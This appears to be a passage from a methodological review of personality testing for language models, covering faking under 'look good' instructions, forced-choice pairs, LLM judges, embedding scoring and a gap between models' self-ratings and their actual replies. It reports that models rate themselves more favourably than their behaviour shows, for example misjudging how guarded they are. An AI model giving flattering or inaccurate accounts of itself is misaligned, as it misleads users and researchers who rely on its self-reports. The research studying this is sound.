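When researchers subtract a model's score under ordinary instructions from its score under instructions to look good, the model's character and its habit of claiming virtues cancel out, and only the deliberate exaggeration remains. A model with a strong habit of claiming virtues would show no larger shift than one without it. On a rating scale it might show a smaller one, because answers near the top of the scale have little room to rise. A small shift can therefore mean that a model resists the instruction, that it was already describing itself too favorably, or that it is too weak to carry out the instruction well.

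The personas make it even harder to learn about training from this design. A model that plays an irritable, disorganised person under honest instructions has to suppress whatever self-image it acquired in training. If it succeeds, its scores reveal little about how it would describe itself. If it fails and makes every persona nicer than assigned by the same amount, the correlation between its scores and the assigned levels won't change.

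Comparing models before and after instruction training on matched pairs would be a closer test. Han and colleagues made such a comparison, but only with ratings. If training only strengthened a general preference for good-sounding statements, answers on matched pairs should change little. A larger change would mean that training had made the model favor some good qualities over others, such as consideration over calmness. The comparison would not show whether this was a distortion or part of the character the developers wanted.

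### Judges of desirability and human benchmarks

Okada and colleagues matched items for desirability using ratings by two language models. Hommel (2023) had proposed that such models could estimate how desirable questionnaire items are, since collecting ratings from people takes time and money. In Okada and colleagues' study, each model's ratings, averaged over 30 rounds, had a reliability above 0.999. That leaves little random error, but the models' ratings could still differ systematically from people's. Okada and colleagues warn that judgments of desirability depend on culture and context, and they recommend collecting new ratings before using the method in other languages or fields.

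The matching should work best for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two raters, whose profiles are also the ones the paper shows as examples. The other seven models are therefore the better test, and forced choice reduced the average shift for all of them too. The remaining shifts in some models could come from imperfect matching, position preferences or chance.

The questionnaire's instructions also told the models to look good in general. People who want a particular job exaggerate the traits it calls for, and forced choice reduces exaggeration least on those traits. The equivalent for a language model would be an instruction to appear suitable as, for example, a medical assistant or a negotiator. To a model playing the medical assistant, a statement about carefulness would then seem more desirable than one about imagination, even if the two had been rated equally desirable for adults in general.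 The near-zero shifts may not carry over to such instructions, because the pairs were not matched for any particular role.

The study's human benchmark is useful mainly for a sense of scale. It comes from the meta-analysis by Speer and colleagues, which covers various scoring methods, situations and questionnaires, not all of them matched for desirability. The language models all answered one carefully matched questionnaire. Okada and colleagues caution that a difference between people and models may therefore come from the methods. According to Ciciora, the psychologist Bo Zhang and his colleagues found graded forced choice harder to fake than ratings in people, so the format does not prevent a closer comparison. That comparison would need a group of people to answer these 30 pairs under the same two instructions.

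The experiment tested nine models from 2025 with one questionnaire and English prompts, always instructing them to play a character, and nobody seems to have repeated it on later models. Shifts were consistently large on ratings but often near zero on pairs. That difference is big enough that it would probably hold for other models, provided the pairs are still matched for the model and the impression it is trying to make. The experiment doesn't show how well the forced-choice test would describe the model itself, because none of the personas was the model's own.

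## Open-ended questions and how the answers become trait scores

An open question gives the model no options to choose from, so a classifier, a language model, a human reader or a similarity calculation has to turn the answer into a trait score. Each method adds its own errors.

### What open questions ask for

The open-ended format closest to a questionnaire rewords each item as a question, such as "To what extent do you worry about things?" Each question still targets one trait, and its keying is known. A request for self-description, such as "Describe your personality in a paragraph", lets the model choose the topics. If the model writes only about its curiosity and patience, a rater has no basis for scoring neuroticism.

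An interview can cover every trait and follow up vague answers, but each answer then depends on the ones before it, as Serapio-García and colleagues objected. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites InCharacter, which interviews models playing characters and compares the results with an existing profile of each character. The paper's own open questions ask characters to recount something they did instead of rating themselves. Raters can also score a model's replies to ordinary user requests, where the model doesn't describe itself.

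### Personality items rewritten for a language model

For *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory into questions about the text a model produces, because a model has no moods or working life to report on. Five psychology experts reviewed the questions and suggested changes.

| Original item describes someone who | Trait | New question asks how far the model |
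|---|---|---|
| is depressed, blue | neuroticism | writes text expressing sadness, hopelessness or low energy |
| does things efficiently | conscientiousness | uses its training data to answer efficiently |
| has a forgiving nature | agreeableness | stays kind when the user is rude |
| is talkative | extraversion | writes long responses |

The rewriting removes questions that make no sense for a chatbot, but it changes what some questions measure. One neuroticism question asks whether the model gives accurate answers, without making things up, on subjects beyond its training data. This concerns factual reliability more than worry or low mood.

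The answers are also self-reports. Zheng and colleagues aimed to measure personality from language alone, but their rater sees only the model's description of how it writes. If a model answers that it "rarely" makes definitive statements, it gets the same score even if it makes them constantly.

The prompt requires one sentence that contains "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never" and explains the choice. The format is only partly open, since the five words work much like a five-point scale.

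The explanation can still show that two different words express the same answer. When Zheng and colleagues listed the five words in reverse order, GPT-4-Turbo changed its word on eight of the 44 questions. In one case it changed from "never" writing disrespectful text to "always" trying to be respectful, which means the same thing. The researchers counted that pair as consistent, which left seven real changes and a weighted kappa of 0.73. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

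When GPT-4-Turbo rated itself on the original items, reversing the scale changed 16 answers and gave a kappa of 0.40. Zheng and colleagues compare this with a kappa of 0.88 for their own system, but they got that figure by reversing the rater's scale. Reversing the scale for the model answering the questions gave 0.73, which is the fairer comparison with 0.40, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.55 to 0.91 and 0.18 to 0.63). The two reversals also differed, because reversing the self-rating scale changed what the numbers meant, so that 1 stood for "Very much like me", whereas reversing the frequency words only changed their order in a list.

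### Classifiers and the text they receive

Early work scored open answers with a zero-shot classifier, a program that sorts text into categories without training on examples of them. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula, 2022) used statements from a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as prompts and had models such as GPT-2 continue each one 30 times. For example, GPT-2 continued "I am full of ideas" with a remark about being a very creative person.

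The classifier takes two inputs, the continuation and a hypothesis such as "This response is characterized by extraversion", and estimates whether the hypothesis follows from the text. Karra and colleagues had it compare the two ends of each trait, for example extraversion and introversion, and converted the resulting probability p to the usual range in a straight line:

score = 1 + 4p

A probability p of 0.5 becomes a score of 3. But p measures the classifier's confidence rather than the strength of the trait, so a sentence that clearly describes a mildly sociable person could get a p of 0.95 and a score of 4.8.

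The wording of the labels also matters. The published list pairs openness with "closeness", which normally means intimacy. A classifier that takes the word in its usual sense would compare openness with intimacy instead of closed-mindedness.

The length of the scored text also affects the results. When Karra and colleagues passed whole documents to the classifier, most scored close to 3, because long texts contain conflicting signals and sentences that show no trait. When they scored only the first sentence of each GPT-2 reply instead of the whole reply, the trait distributions changed, most of all for openness.

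A more basic weakness is that a model's profile may depend on which statements the questionnaire contains. GPT-2 continued "I don't talk a lot" by calling itself an introvert, as any coherent continuation would. A model that only continues each statement will agree with all of them. Karra and colleagues found that the text GPT-2 generated without the questionnaire had almost the same trait distributions as text of the kind it was trained on. When the questionnaire supplied the opening lines, the distributions moved well away from that text. They concluded that the questionnaire brought out the model's own traits, but the statements could have introduced them. Comparing continuations of forward- and reverse-keyed statements would help separate the two explanations.

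The 2022 study tested only models that continue text. A later revision added GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest median scores for agreeableness (4.41) and extraversion (4.06). The method does not show how much of these scores comes from the model and how much from the classifier.

### A language model as judge

An LLM judge receives the answer, usually with the question and the name of the trait, and returns a number. The judge in LMLPA had only brief labels for the five points, from very disagreeable to very agreeable, for example. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs a rubric for each of their 18 questions, which describes the behaviour that earns each score. For one question about assertiveness, a facet of extraversion, the rubric amounts to this:

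| Score | Behaviour in the answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hardly ever gives an opinion and is happy for others to take control |
| 2 | Drops hints, and gives up if nobody reacts or someone objects slightly |
| 3 | Gives an opinion but leaves the outcome to the others |
| 4 | Gives an opinion with reasons and tries again after opposition, without always leading to the end |
| 5 | Steers the others towards a preferred outcome and keeps persuading them when they disagree |

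Suppose the question is "Tell me about a time your group was about to make a decision you disagreed with", and the model, in character, writes: "They had picked a restaurant for the team dinner that I thought was too loud for some of our colleagues, and I told them so. Two people objected, so I explained again and suggested a quieter place nearby. Then we voted, and the loud one won, which was fine."

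One judge might point to the second attempt and the reasons given, and choose 4. A stricter judge might decide that accepting a vote leaves the outcome to the others, and choose 3. Both could quote the answer in support. Zhang and colleagues allow scores with one decimal place and average three separate calls to the judge, so invented results could look like this:

| | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 | Average |
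|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.93 |
| Judge B | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.07 |

Averaging reduces the random variation within each judge but not the 0.87 gap between them. If the judges agree on the other two assertiveness questions, their trait scores differ by only 0.29. If Judge B is equally strict on every question, their trait scores differ by the full 0.87, which is about one standard deviation among people on the Big Five Inventory.

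Reverse-keyed questions do not remove this error. Four of the nine conscientiousness questions in LMLPA ask about failings, such as missing important details, so a respondent who writes "often" whatever the question says will gain little. The judge, however, scores how conscientious each answer sounds, and has already allowed for the keying. Its habit of scoring high or low therefore affects every question in the same direction. In the notation used earlier, where p is the share of reverse-keyed items,

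score = trait + (1 − 2p) × respondent's bias + judge's shift

For the nine conscientiousness questions, only a ninth of the respondent's bias remains in the score, but all of the judge's shift does.

Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent some of these errors by telling the judge to ignore vivid writing and length, to quote three to five passages as evidence, and to look for signs that an answer fails the higher levels before giving a fairly high score. They then rescored the answers with two other judges under the same instructions. The scores' correlation with an outside measure of the characters' personalities was 0.60 for the original judge and 0.58 for each of the others.

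A high correlation between judges' scores supports comparisons between characters, but the correlation would stay the same if one judge scored every character 0.87 lower. A study that reports a single chatbot's agreeableness depends on the absolute level of the scores, so it needs a different check, such as comparing the judge's scores with human scores for the same answers.

### Human raters as the standard

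Human raters get the same inputs as a judge and give the same kind of score. In the LMLPA study, Zheng and colleagues had three psychologists score GPT-4-Turbo's 44 answers from 1 to 5. The psychologists' scores correlated above 0.8 with one another, so they largely agreed on which answers expressed more of a trait. Zheng and colleagues then compared three automatic raters with the psychologists.

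| Automatic rater | Correlation with each of the three human raters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.83 to 0.88 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| BART-Large-MNLI (a zero-shot classifier) | 0.70 to 0.81 |

The agreement is high, but these answers were unusually easy to score. Each was one sentence long and contained a frequency word, so a rater could nearly determine the score from a word like "rarely" and whether the question described a strength or a failing. The result is weaker evidence of agreement on paragraphs of free text. All the answers came from one model, GPT-4-Turbo, which also scored them.

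A model rater that agreed with people was not always stable either. When Zheng and colleagues reversed the rater's scale, so that 5 stood for the negative end of the trait, GPT-4-Turbo's scores had a kappa of 0.88 with its earlier ones. Llama-3-8B's had a kappa of only 0.28, although it had matched the human raters fairly well on the original scale. Using a model as the rater can therefore bring back the directional biases that affect rating questionnaires.

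Human raters get tired, cost more than a program, and may read an assistant's politeness as warmth, as they would with a person. Zheng and colleagues mention fatigue and bias as reasons for automating the task. A small set of human scores is still the most direct way to find out whether an automatic judge is too strict or too lenient, provided the researcher compares average scores as well as correlations.

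### Similarity to reference statements

Another method does not use a judge. The researcher writes one reference statement for each point on the scale and measures which one the answer resembles most. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested a version that Maier and colleagues had proposed for market research. An embedding model turns the answer and each of the five statements into a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. The cosine similarity between two lists is close to 1 when the texts have similar meanings.

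Suppose an answer about rereading an application at midnight has similarities of 0.81, 0.83, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.87 to five statements that run from very calm to very worried. The values lie close together because all the texts concern the same subject. The method therefore stretches them so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1:

stretched value = (similarity − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This gives 0, 0.29, 0.57, 1 and 0.86. The next step turns these values into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e^(value/τ). A smaller τ gives more weight to the closest statement. With τ = 0.2, the weights are about 0.00, 0.02, 0.07, 0.61 and 0.30. The weighted average of the scale points is 4.18, which rounds to 4. Without the stretching, the average would be 3.17, and the worried answer would count as neutral.

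The wording of the reference statements had a larger effect than any other setting Vera Pichardo tried. With formal statements, such as "I am very dissatisfied. The experience was poor", the best setting matched the expected rating for 9 of 17 answers. With statements that sounded like real customers ("Terrible. I was frustrated and angry the entire time..."), it matched 14. Putting the survey question before each statement reduced the number to 11, because the shared words made the statements more alike.

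The 17 answers had also been used to choose the settings. On a larger set of 69 answers about eight topics, the method matched the expected rating in about two thirds of cases and came within one point in 91%. Exact matches ranged from 90% for satisfaction to 33% for importance. A different embedding model raised the overall exact-match rate to 77%, but importance stayed at 33%. Hedged answers and understatement caused many of the errors. An answer like "I may have glanced at the application once or twice" could cause similar errors in a personality test.

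LLM judges did better on the same answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the expected rating in 87% of cases and GPT-4o in 83%, and neither was off by more than one point. Vera Pichardo argues that similarity scoring is still useful because the program that scores the text is independent of the model that wrote it.

To test whether a model is biased when it scores its own writing, Vera Pichardo had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 345 survey answers, each meant to express a particular rating, and scored them in three ways.

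| Rater | Exact matches | Average error | Variance of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Similarity method | 50% | +0.08 | 0.87 |

Vera Pichardo calls the judges' lower error variance a distortion, "variance compression". But we would expect a more accurate rater's errors to cluster closely around a small value. It is more worrying that both judges scored too low on average. Claude may have written gloomier answers than it was asked for, but most of its errors when judging human-written answers were also underestimates. GPT-4o and Claude gave the same score to 86% of the texts, so two judges can agree with each other and share a bias.

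The experiments covered attitudes such as satisfaction and trust, not personality. Using the method for the Big Five would require new reference statements for each trait. The gap between formal and natural wording suggests that the scores would depend heavily on how the researcher worded those statements.

### Refusals and "as an AI" answers

When asked about its evening, a model may reply that, as an AI, it has no evenings. A human rater can leave this answer unscored, but an automatic method will usually score it unless the researcher has set it up to handle such answers differently.

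The similarity method returns a score even if the answer resembles none of the five statements, because its stretching step always sets the highest similarity to 1. Its confidence measure uses the stretched values, so it wouldn't detect the problem. A classifier that has to choose between two ends of a trait has much the same flaw. With either method, an irrelevant answer may get a score that looks valid.

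A judge with a rubric can mistake a refusal for evidence of a trait. Under the assertiveness rubric, a refusal could look like the answer of someone who never gives an opinion and earn a 1. Under the rubric for emotional volatility, a facet of neuroticism, a calm refusal shows no mood swings and could also earn a 1, which is the desirable end of that scale. A model that refused every question would then appear unassertive and emotionally stable.

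Rewording the items for language models, as LMLPA does, should reduce the number of disclaimers. It is safer to give answers that no rater can score a separate code and publish it alongside the trait scores, as Shao and colleagues did for their questionnaires.

### Ratings, scenario choices and open answers on one scale

Zhang and colleagues scored three formats on the same scale from 1 to 5, covering the same six facets, such as assertiveness, respectfulness and creative imagination. Models playing a character rated themselves on 18 items, chose what they would do in 30 everyday situations, and answered 18 open questions. Each model completed the ratings five times with the items in different orders, and the researchers took the median. Every option in a situation had a score fixed in advance, so the choices needed no judge. Zhang and colleagues call this part forced choice, although the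 models only selected an option from a list.

The tests used four models and 275 characters. Of the characters, 75 were fictional characters or public figures whose personalities users of a website had voted on. The other 200 came from single conversations between anonymous users and chatbots. The table shows how well the choices and open answers agreed with the ratings across characters, averaged over the six facets.

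| Characters | Choices: correlation | Choices: concordance | Open answers: correlation | Open answers: concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known characters | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Chatbot users (WildChat) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Chatbot users (LMSYS) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

Concordance is a stricter measure, which also falls when one format gives higher or more widely spread scores than the other. If the spreads were equal and the average scores differed by m standard deviations, a correlation of r would give a concordance of

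2r / (2 + m²)

By this formula, the gaps for the open answers correspond to level differences of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 standard deviations. The real differences in level are probably smaller, because part of each gap comes from differences in spread. Either way, a character's open-ended score can't be used directly in place of its rating, even though the two rank characters in a similar order.

The open answers agreed less with the ratings than the choices did on every facet and in all three groups. Zhang and colleagues expected this, because the judge adds noise. But the same model produced all three sets of answers from the same character description, so some of the agreement could come from its general response style. They therefore checked whether scores for the same facet agreed more across formats than scores for different facets did. This held in 68% of tests for the well-known characters.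 Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination failed most of them. They also tried to use each character's answers to pick out its ratings from those of all 75 characters. They found the right character in 15% of cases with the choices and 10% with the open answers, compared with about 1% by chance.

The ratings correlated with the website votes, which serve as an outside check, at 0.62, the choices at 0.57 and the open answers at 0.52. These averages include a condition in which the prompt stated the character's traits. When the model had to infer the personality from dialogue, all three correlations were only about 0.4. The format made little difference there, presumably because the model didn't know enough about the character.

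The formats rank differently when compared by the size of their errors. The open answers differed from the votes by an average of 0.78 to 0.88 points, depending on the model, and the choices by 0.87 to 0.98. A judge that avoids the ends of the scale would produce this pattern, since scores near the middle are seldom far wrong. The votes are also rough, because users voted on the five broad traits and not on the facets.

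Open-ended questions also take more computation. Each of the 18 questions requires one call to the model and three to the judge, for a total of 72 calls for each combination of character and model. The 30 forced-choice questions require only 30 calls.

### Whether open answers are less flattering

None of these four studies compared open answers under honest and fake-good instructions, so they don't show whether the format reduces socially desirable answering. It might, but open questions lack the matched alternatives of forced choice, and many of the LMLPA questions have an obvious good answer. For example, few assistants would admit to writing disrespectful text or missing important details.

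People may find it harder to exaggerate when a question asks for a specific episode, because they have to remember or invent one. Zhang and colleagues use a judge that scores concrete behaviour, so merely claiming to be assertive should add little to the score. This does little to stop a language model from exaggerating, because it can write a detailed, flattering story about a meeting that never took place.

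Zheng and colleagues found something that looks like flattery in the models' scores. They gave three models descriptions that set one trait at a level from 1 to 5, then compared that level with the score from the open questions. The scores generally rose with the assigned level but seldom reached the unflattering end. Models told to be extremely disagreeable mostly scored 2 or 3 for agreeableness, and Llama-3-8B's neuroticism fell to about 2 when the description called for a 5. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training kept them from scoring at that end.

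The questions may also have contributed. A model might have to play an unkind farmer and then say how far it trusts users' prompts. Because that question is about an AI, many models would probably drop the character to answer it. The judge could also have avoided the lowest scores. The researchers didn't give the same descriptions to models answering on a rating scale, so it is unclear whether open-ended questions made the scores more or less flattering.

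A direct test could reuse Zhang and colleagues' materials, with honest and fake-good instructions for all three formats. Subtracting the scores in one condition from those in the other would cancel a judge's constant strictness or leniency, as long as the scores stayed away from the ends of the scale, but not a judge's preference for polished writing, because a model trying to impress may also write better. To check for that preference, human raters who didn't know which instruction the model had received could score a sample of the answers.

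## Whether test scores match what models write in ordinary use

A rating scale, a set of matched pairs and an open question can give one model three different profiles, and the scores alone don't show which is most accurate. Psychologists compare people's test scores with something outside the test, such as job performance. For a chatbot, the obvious comparison is with the text it writes when a user asks for advice or a travel plan. If matched pairs predicted that text better than ratings of the same statements did, researchers would have a good reason to prefer pairs, even if their scores were less reliable.

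Researchers can check whether one model's traits rank in the same order on the test and in its replies, or whether the models that score highest on a trait also show it most in their replies. The two checks can give different results. For example, if every model rated itself a point too agreeable, the models would stay in the same order on agreeableness, but the trait could move from third to first place within each model's profile.

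### Questionnaires against replies to real queries

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Song, Choi and colleagues checked how traits ranked within each of eight open models from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI, which had 4 to 235 billion parameters. This is a different team from the one that reversed the answer options in 2023. Each model rated the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory and the ten items of its short version by choosing a phrase from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". The researchers presented every item with the scale in both directions and averaged the answers. They did the same with two questionnaires about values such as security and achievement.

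The measure of behaviour was Value Portrait, a collection of 104 real queries with five ready-made replies each. Some queries are messages to chatbots, and others are Reddit posts or letters to the advice column Dear Abby. To produce the tags for these replies, 681 people completed short questionnaires and rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply is tagged "agreeableness" if people's ratings of it correlated at 0.30 or more with their agreeableness scores. The tags therefore depend on who identified with a reply, and no LLM judge is involved.

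The models did not write anything for this part. The researchers calculated how probable each ready-made reply was as the model's answer to the query. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, so it is always negative and lies closer to zero for a more probable reply. A trait's score is

score = average over queries of (average log-probability of the replies tagged with the trait)

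Averaging within each query first keeps a query with three agreeable replies from counting three times. The scores cannot be compared between models, so the researchers compared only how the traits ranked within each model. The table shows two of the models, with ranks in brackets.

| Trait | Qwen2.5-72B, ratings | Qwen2.5-72B, replies | Gemma3-27B, ratings | Gemma3-27B, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
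| Openness | 4.80 (3) | −171.5 (1) | 4.35 (2) | −285.5 (4) |
| Conscientiousness | 5.00 (1) | −189.3 (2) | 4.33 (3) | −291.8 (5) |
| Extraversion | 3.88 (4) | −192.3 (4) | 3.25 (4) | −270.9 (1) |
| Agreeableness | 4.89 (2) | −191.1 (3) | 4.72 (1) | −284.9 (3) |
| Neuroticism | 2.00 (5) | −208.5 (5) | 2.38 (5) | −282.8 (2) |

With n traits and a difference d between the two ranks of each trait, the rank correlation is

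ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

For Qwen2.5-72B the squared differences add up to 6, which gives 0.70. For Gemma3-27B they add up to 30, which gives −0.50.

Averaged over the eight models, the long and short questionnaires agreed at 0.77, but the models' replies agreed with the long questionnaire at 0.26 and with the short one at 0.11. The results for values were similar, with 0.74 between the two questionnaires and about 0.3 between questionnaires and replies.

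Correlations between random orders of five traits have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the figure for any single model means little, and an average of 0.26 over eight models is hard to distinguish from zero. The gap between 0.77 and the two lower figures is more reliable (p = 0.016), although part of it is expected because the ten-item questionnaire is an abridged version of the longer one. One model, Qwen3-235B, showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of only 0.21 between the two questionnaires but 0.90 between its replies and the long questionnaire.

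The scoring also favours short replies, so Song and colleagues repeated the analysis with the average log-probability per token. Agreement for the Big Five stayed low, at 0.17 and 0.14. This change does not fix another problem, which is that the traits are scored on different queries. Agreeableness has tagged replies to 53 queries and neuroticism to only five. If the replies to those five queries happened to be unusual, neuroticism would score low whatever the model's character, and it did rank last in six of the eight models. Subtracting the average score of all five replies to a query from each reply's score would remove this effect.

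Song and colleagues examined whether questionnaires and replies are related in people. They tagged the replies using four fifths of the participants and tested the tags on the rest. People rated replies higher when the tags matched their own questionnaire profile, but the partial correlation for the Big Five was only 0.034. A small correlation is expected because single ratings are noisy, and with 24,320 ratings it is statistically reliable. The two measures therefore have something in common, but the result does not establish how closely a model's replies should follow its questionnaire scores.

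### Wording that reveals the trait

On the long questionnaire, an item's trait explained 49% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 9% when the researchers shuffled the trait labels. Trait explained about 2% of the variation in the probabilities a model gave the replies, no more than shuffled labels would. A model that rated itself agreeable on one item tended to do so on the next, but a model that gave one agreeable reply a high probability was not especially likely to favour another.

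Song and colleagues think this consistency arises because the questionnaire items make it obvious what they measure. The item "has a forgiving nature" practically names agreeableness. By contrast, one Value Portrait query for agreeableness is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and nothing in it points to the trait. The researchers asked seven of the models whether each item measured a given trait and scored the answers with F1, which reaches 1 only if a model finds every matching item and makes no false matches. The scores averaged 0.83 for the long questionnaire and 0.09 for the queries with their replies.

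The comparison is harder to interpret for the Big Five than for values. When the researchers scored the replies by how much held-out people identified with them, the replies clustered by value tag but not by trait tag. The missing pattern in the models' trait scores could therefore come partly from the collection of replies.

A second experiment tests the explanation more directly. The researchers rewrote all 44 items of the long questionnaire to make the trait less obvious, without changing the keying or the five response options. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The models' F1 for recognising the trait fell from 0.85 to 0.68. The share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49% to 24%, and dropped in every model. Agreement between the test scores and the models' replies rose from 0.26 to 0.46.

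Noise could explain the lower consistency if the rewritten items were simply harder for a chatbot to answer, but it should not bring the questionnaire scores closer to the replies. The 0.20 rise in agreement could still be chance, since it comes from only five traits and eight models. If it holds up, wording accounts for part of the gap on a rating scale, because the response format did not change. Matched pairs would not solve this problem, because items that sound equally good, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", can still make it obvious which trait each one measures.

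The study also offers some evidence on whether the flattering profile reflects a model's character or only a habit in how it rates itself. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction training. Self-ratings of agreeableness and two values related to kindness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the scores from the replies rose in seven and fell in five. The average agreement between the Big Five questionnaire and the replies fell from 0.53 to 0.28, but it fell in only two of the four pairs and did not change in the other two, so this is thin evidence. Still, if training had given the models a kinder character, their replies should have become kinder too.

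### The limits of fixed replies

A model might never write any of the five ready-made replies. To check this, the researchers had each model write ten replies of its own to every query and ranked all 15 by log-probability. The best fixed reply had a median rank of 4 overall, but 11 for both Gemma models. This means that in at least half of the queries, all ten replies that Gemma wrote were more probable than any of the fixed ones. The Gemma trait profiles therefore show which reply is most probable among several that the models are unlikely to write.

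For the GPT-OSS models, the median rank was 1. The ranking used summed log-probabilities, which favour shorter replies, so this may only mean that the fixed replies were shorter than the models' own. Song and colleagues place their measure between questionnaires and free writing, and do not claim that it captures what a model writes unprompted. They chose it because they consider labelling free text too prone to error.

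They also assigned seven of the models personas, such as a person over 80 or a right-wing person, and measured how the models' values shifted. On the long values questionnaire, the shifts resembled the differences between real groups in the European Social Survey, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60, where 1 means the same direction. In the replies, the average was −0.03. Okada and colleagues also relied on questionnaire answers when they tested how well matched pairs recovered their personas' traits, so a model could have described a persona accurately without writing like it. Their prompts did describe each trait with adjectives, though, which gives a model more information than a demographic label.

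### Choosing what to do in a scenario

A test that has a model make a decision instead of describing itself is closer to behaviour, and nobody has to score free text. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this kind called TRAIT. It has 8,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 for each of eight traits: the Big Five, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

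GPT-4 expanded 71 items from two human questionnaires, including the Big Five Inventory, into 1,600 more specific descriptions. For each description, it chose five everyday situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge and wrote a scenario for each. In one extraversion scenario, someone walks to clear their mind but finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful. The model being tested then picks one of four actions, two that suit a person high on the trait, such as keeping the social walks, and two that suit a person low on it, such as starting solo walks. Two psychologists judged whether options were high or low in a sample of 200 questions, and their judgments matched the intended labels 97.5% of the time.

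The researchers read the answer from the probabilities of the four options and averaged over two arrangements. The table compares TRAIT's Big Five questions with two rating questionnaires, using percentages averaged over eight models, seven of which had only 2 to 8 billion parameters.

| | Big Five Inventory | IPIP-NEO | TRAIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals in free text | 53.9 | 49.5 | 3.1 |
| Refusals in multiple choice | 30.8 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
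| Answers that changed with the instructions | 37.2 | 44.5 | 31.6 |
| Answers that changed with the option order | 62.0 | 62.3 | 33.5 |
| Answers that changed when the item was paraphrased | 22.9 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Scores that moved in the direction of an assigned personality | 45.0 | 40.0 | 77.5 |

TRAIT's clearest gain over the questionnaires is that models almost stopped refusing to answer, presumably because a question about a walk doesn't ask them to describe themselves. Sensitivity to option order also halved, which may be partly due to the number of possible answers, since a model answering on a five-point scale can change its answer by a single step. TRAIT was no less sensitive to paraphrasing than the questionnaires.

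The scenario also strongly affected the models' choices. Each description appears in five scenarios, and for agreeableness the choices split three to two in 52% of cases. Coin tosses would split that way 62.5% of the time. Choices on conscientiousness were more consistent, and all five were the same in 46% of cases. The result of a short scenario test of agreeableness would therefore depend heavily on which scenarios it included.

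TRAIT and rating scales have given different results for how instruction tuning changes a model's personality scores. On TRAIT, Lee and colleagues found that an instruction-tuned version of Llama-2-7B scored 23 points out of 100 higher than the base model on agreeableness, 23 lower on extraversion and 8 lower on openness. When Han and colleagues used the Big Five Inventory, a rating scale, instruction-tuned models rated themselves higher on openness, and their extraversion did not change significantly. The two studies used different models, so the test format is only one possible reason for the difference.

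To see whether the training text could explain the changes in trait scores, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to label text as high or low on each trait. For seven of the eight traits, the balance of high and low examples in the instruction data matched the direction of the score change. This links the scores to real text, but it isn't independent evidence because the classifier learned the traits from TRAIT's questions.

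All four actions in a TRAIT question concern the same trait, so the test is not forced choice in the psychometric sense. A model can recognise the considerate or careful action and pick it because it sounds good. Lee and colleagues left open-ended writing to future work, so TRAIT's fewer refusals, steadier answers and better response to assigned personalities do not establish that its scores predict what a model writes.

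### Items written for language models

Another possible reason for the gap is that human questionnaires ask chatbots about parties and moods. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tests this by keeping the five-point rating scale but replacing the items with statements about things chatbots do, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". A factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings correlate across models, produced five scales from 240 of these statements: responsiveness, deference, guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness and verbosity. All five were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

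For the comparison with behaviour, each of the 25 models answered 20 realistic user prompts five times, giving 2,500 replies. A group of 151 paid participants rated 300 of the replies on the five qualities, and three language models rated all 2,500. The next table shows correlations across the 25 models.

| Scale | Self-ratings and human ratings | Reliability of the human ratings | Corrected correlation | Human ratings and LLM judges |
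|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

The corrected column estimates what the correlation would be without measurement error:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of self-ratings × reliability of human ratings)

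The average correlation between models' self-ratings and human ratings was 0.09. The guardedness row shows that unreliable human ratings can't explain this. Human raters and LLM judges agreed fairly well on which models were guarded, but the models' self-ratings were unrelated to those judgments. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, while people rated it nearly two standard deviations more guarded than average. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself about two standard deviations less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

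Only verbosity showed a sizeable correlation, and that is uncertain because with 25 models the margin of error runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-rated verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (a correlation of 0.12). Self-ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's, so a researcher who relied on the judges alone would have concluded that the scale worked.

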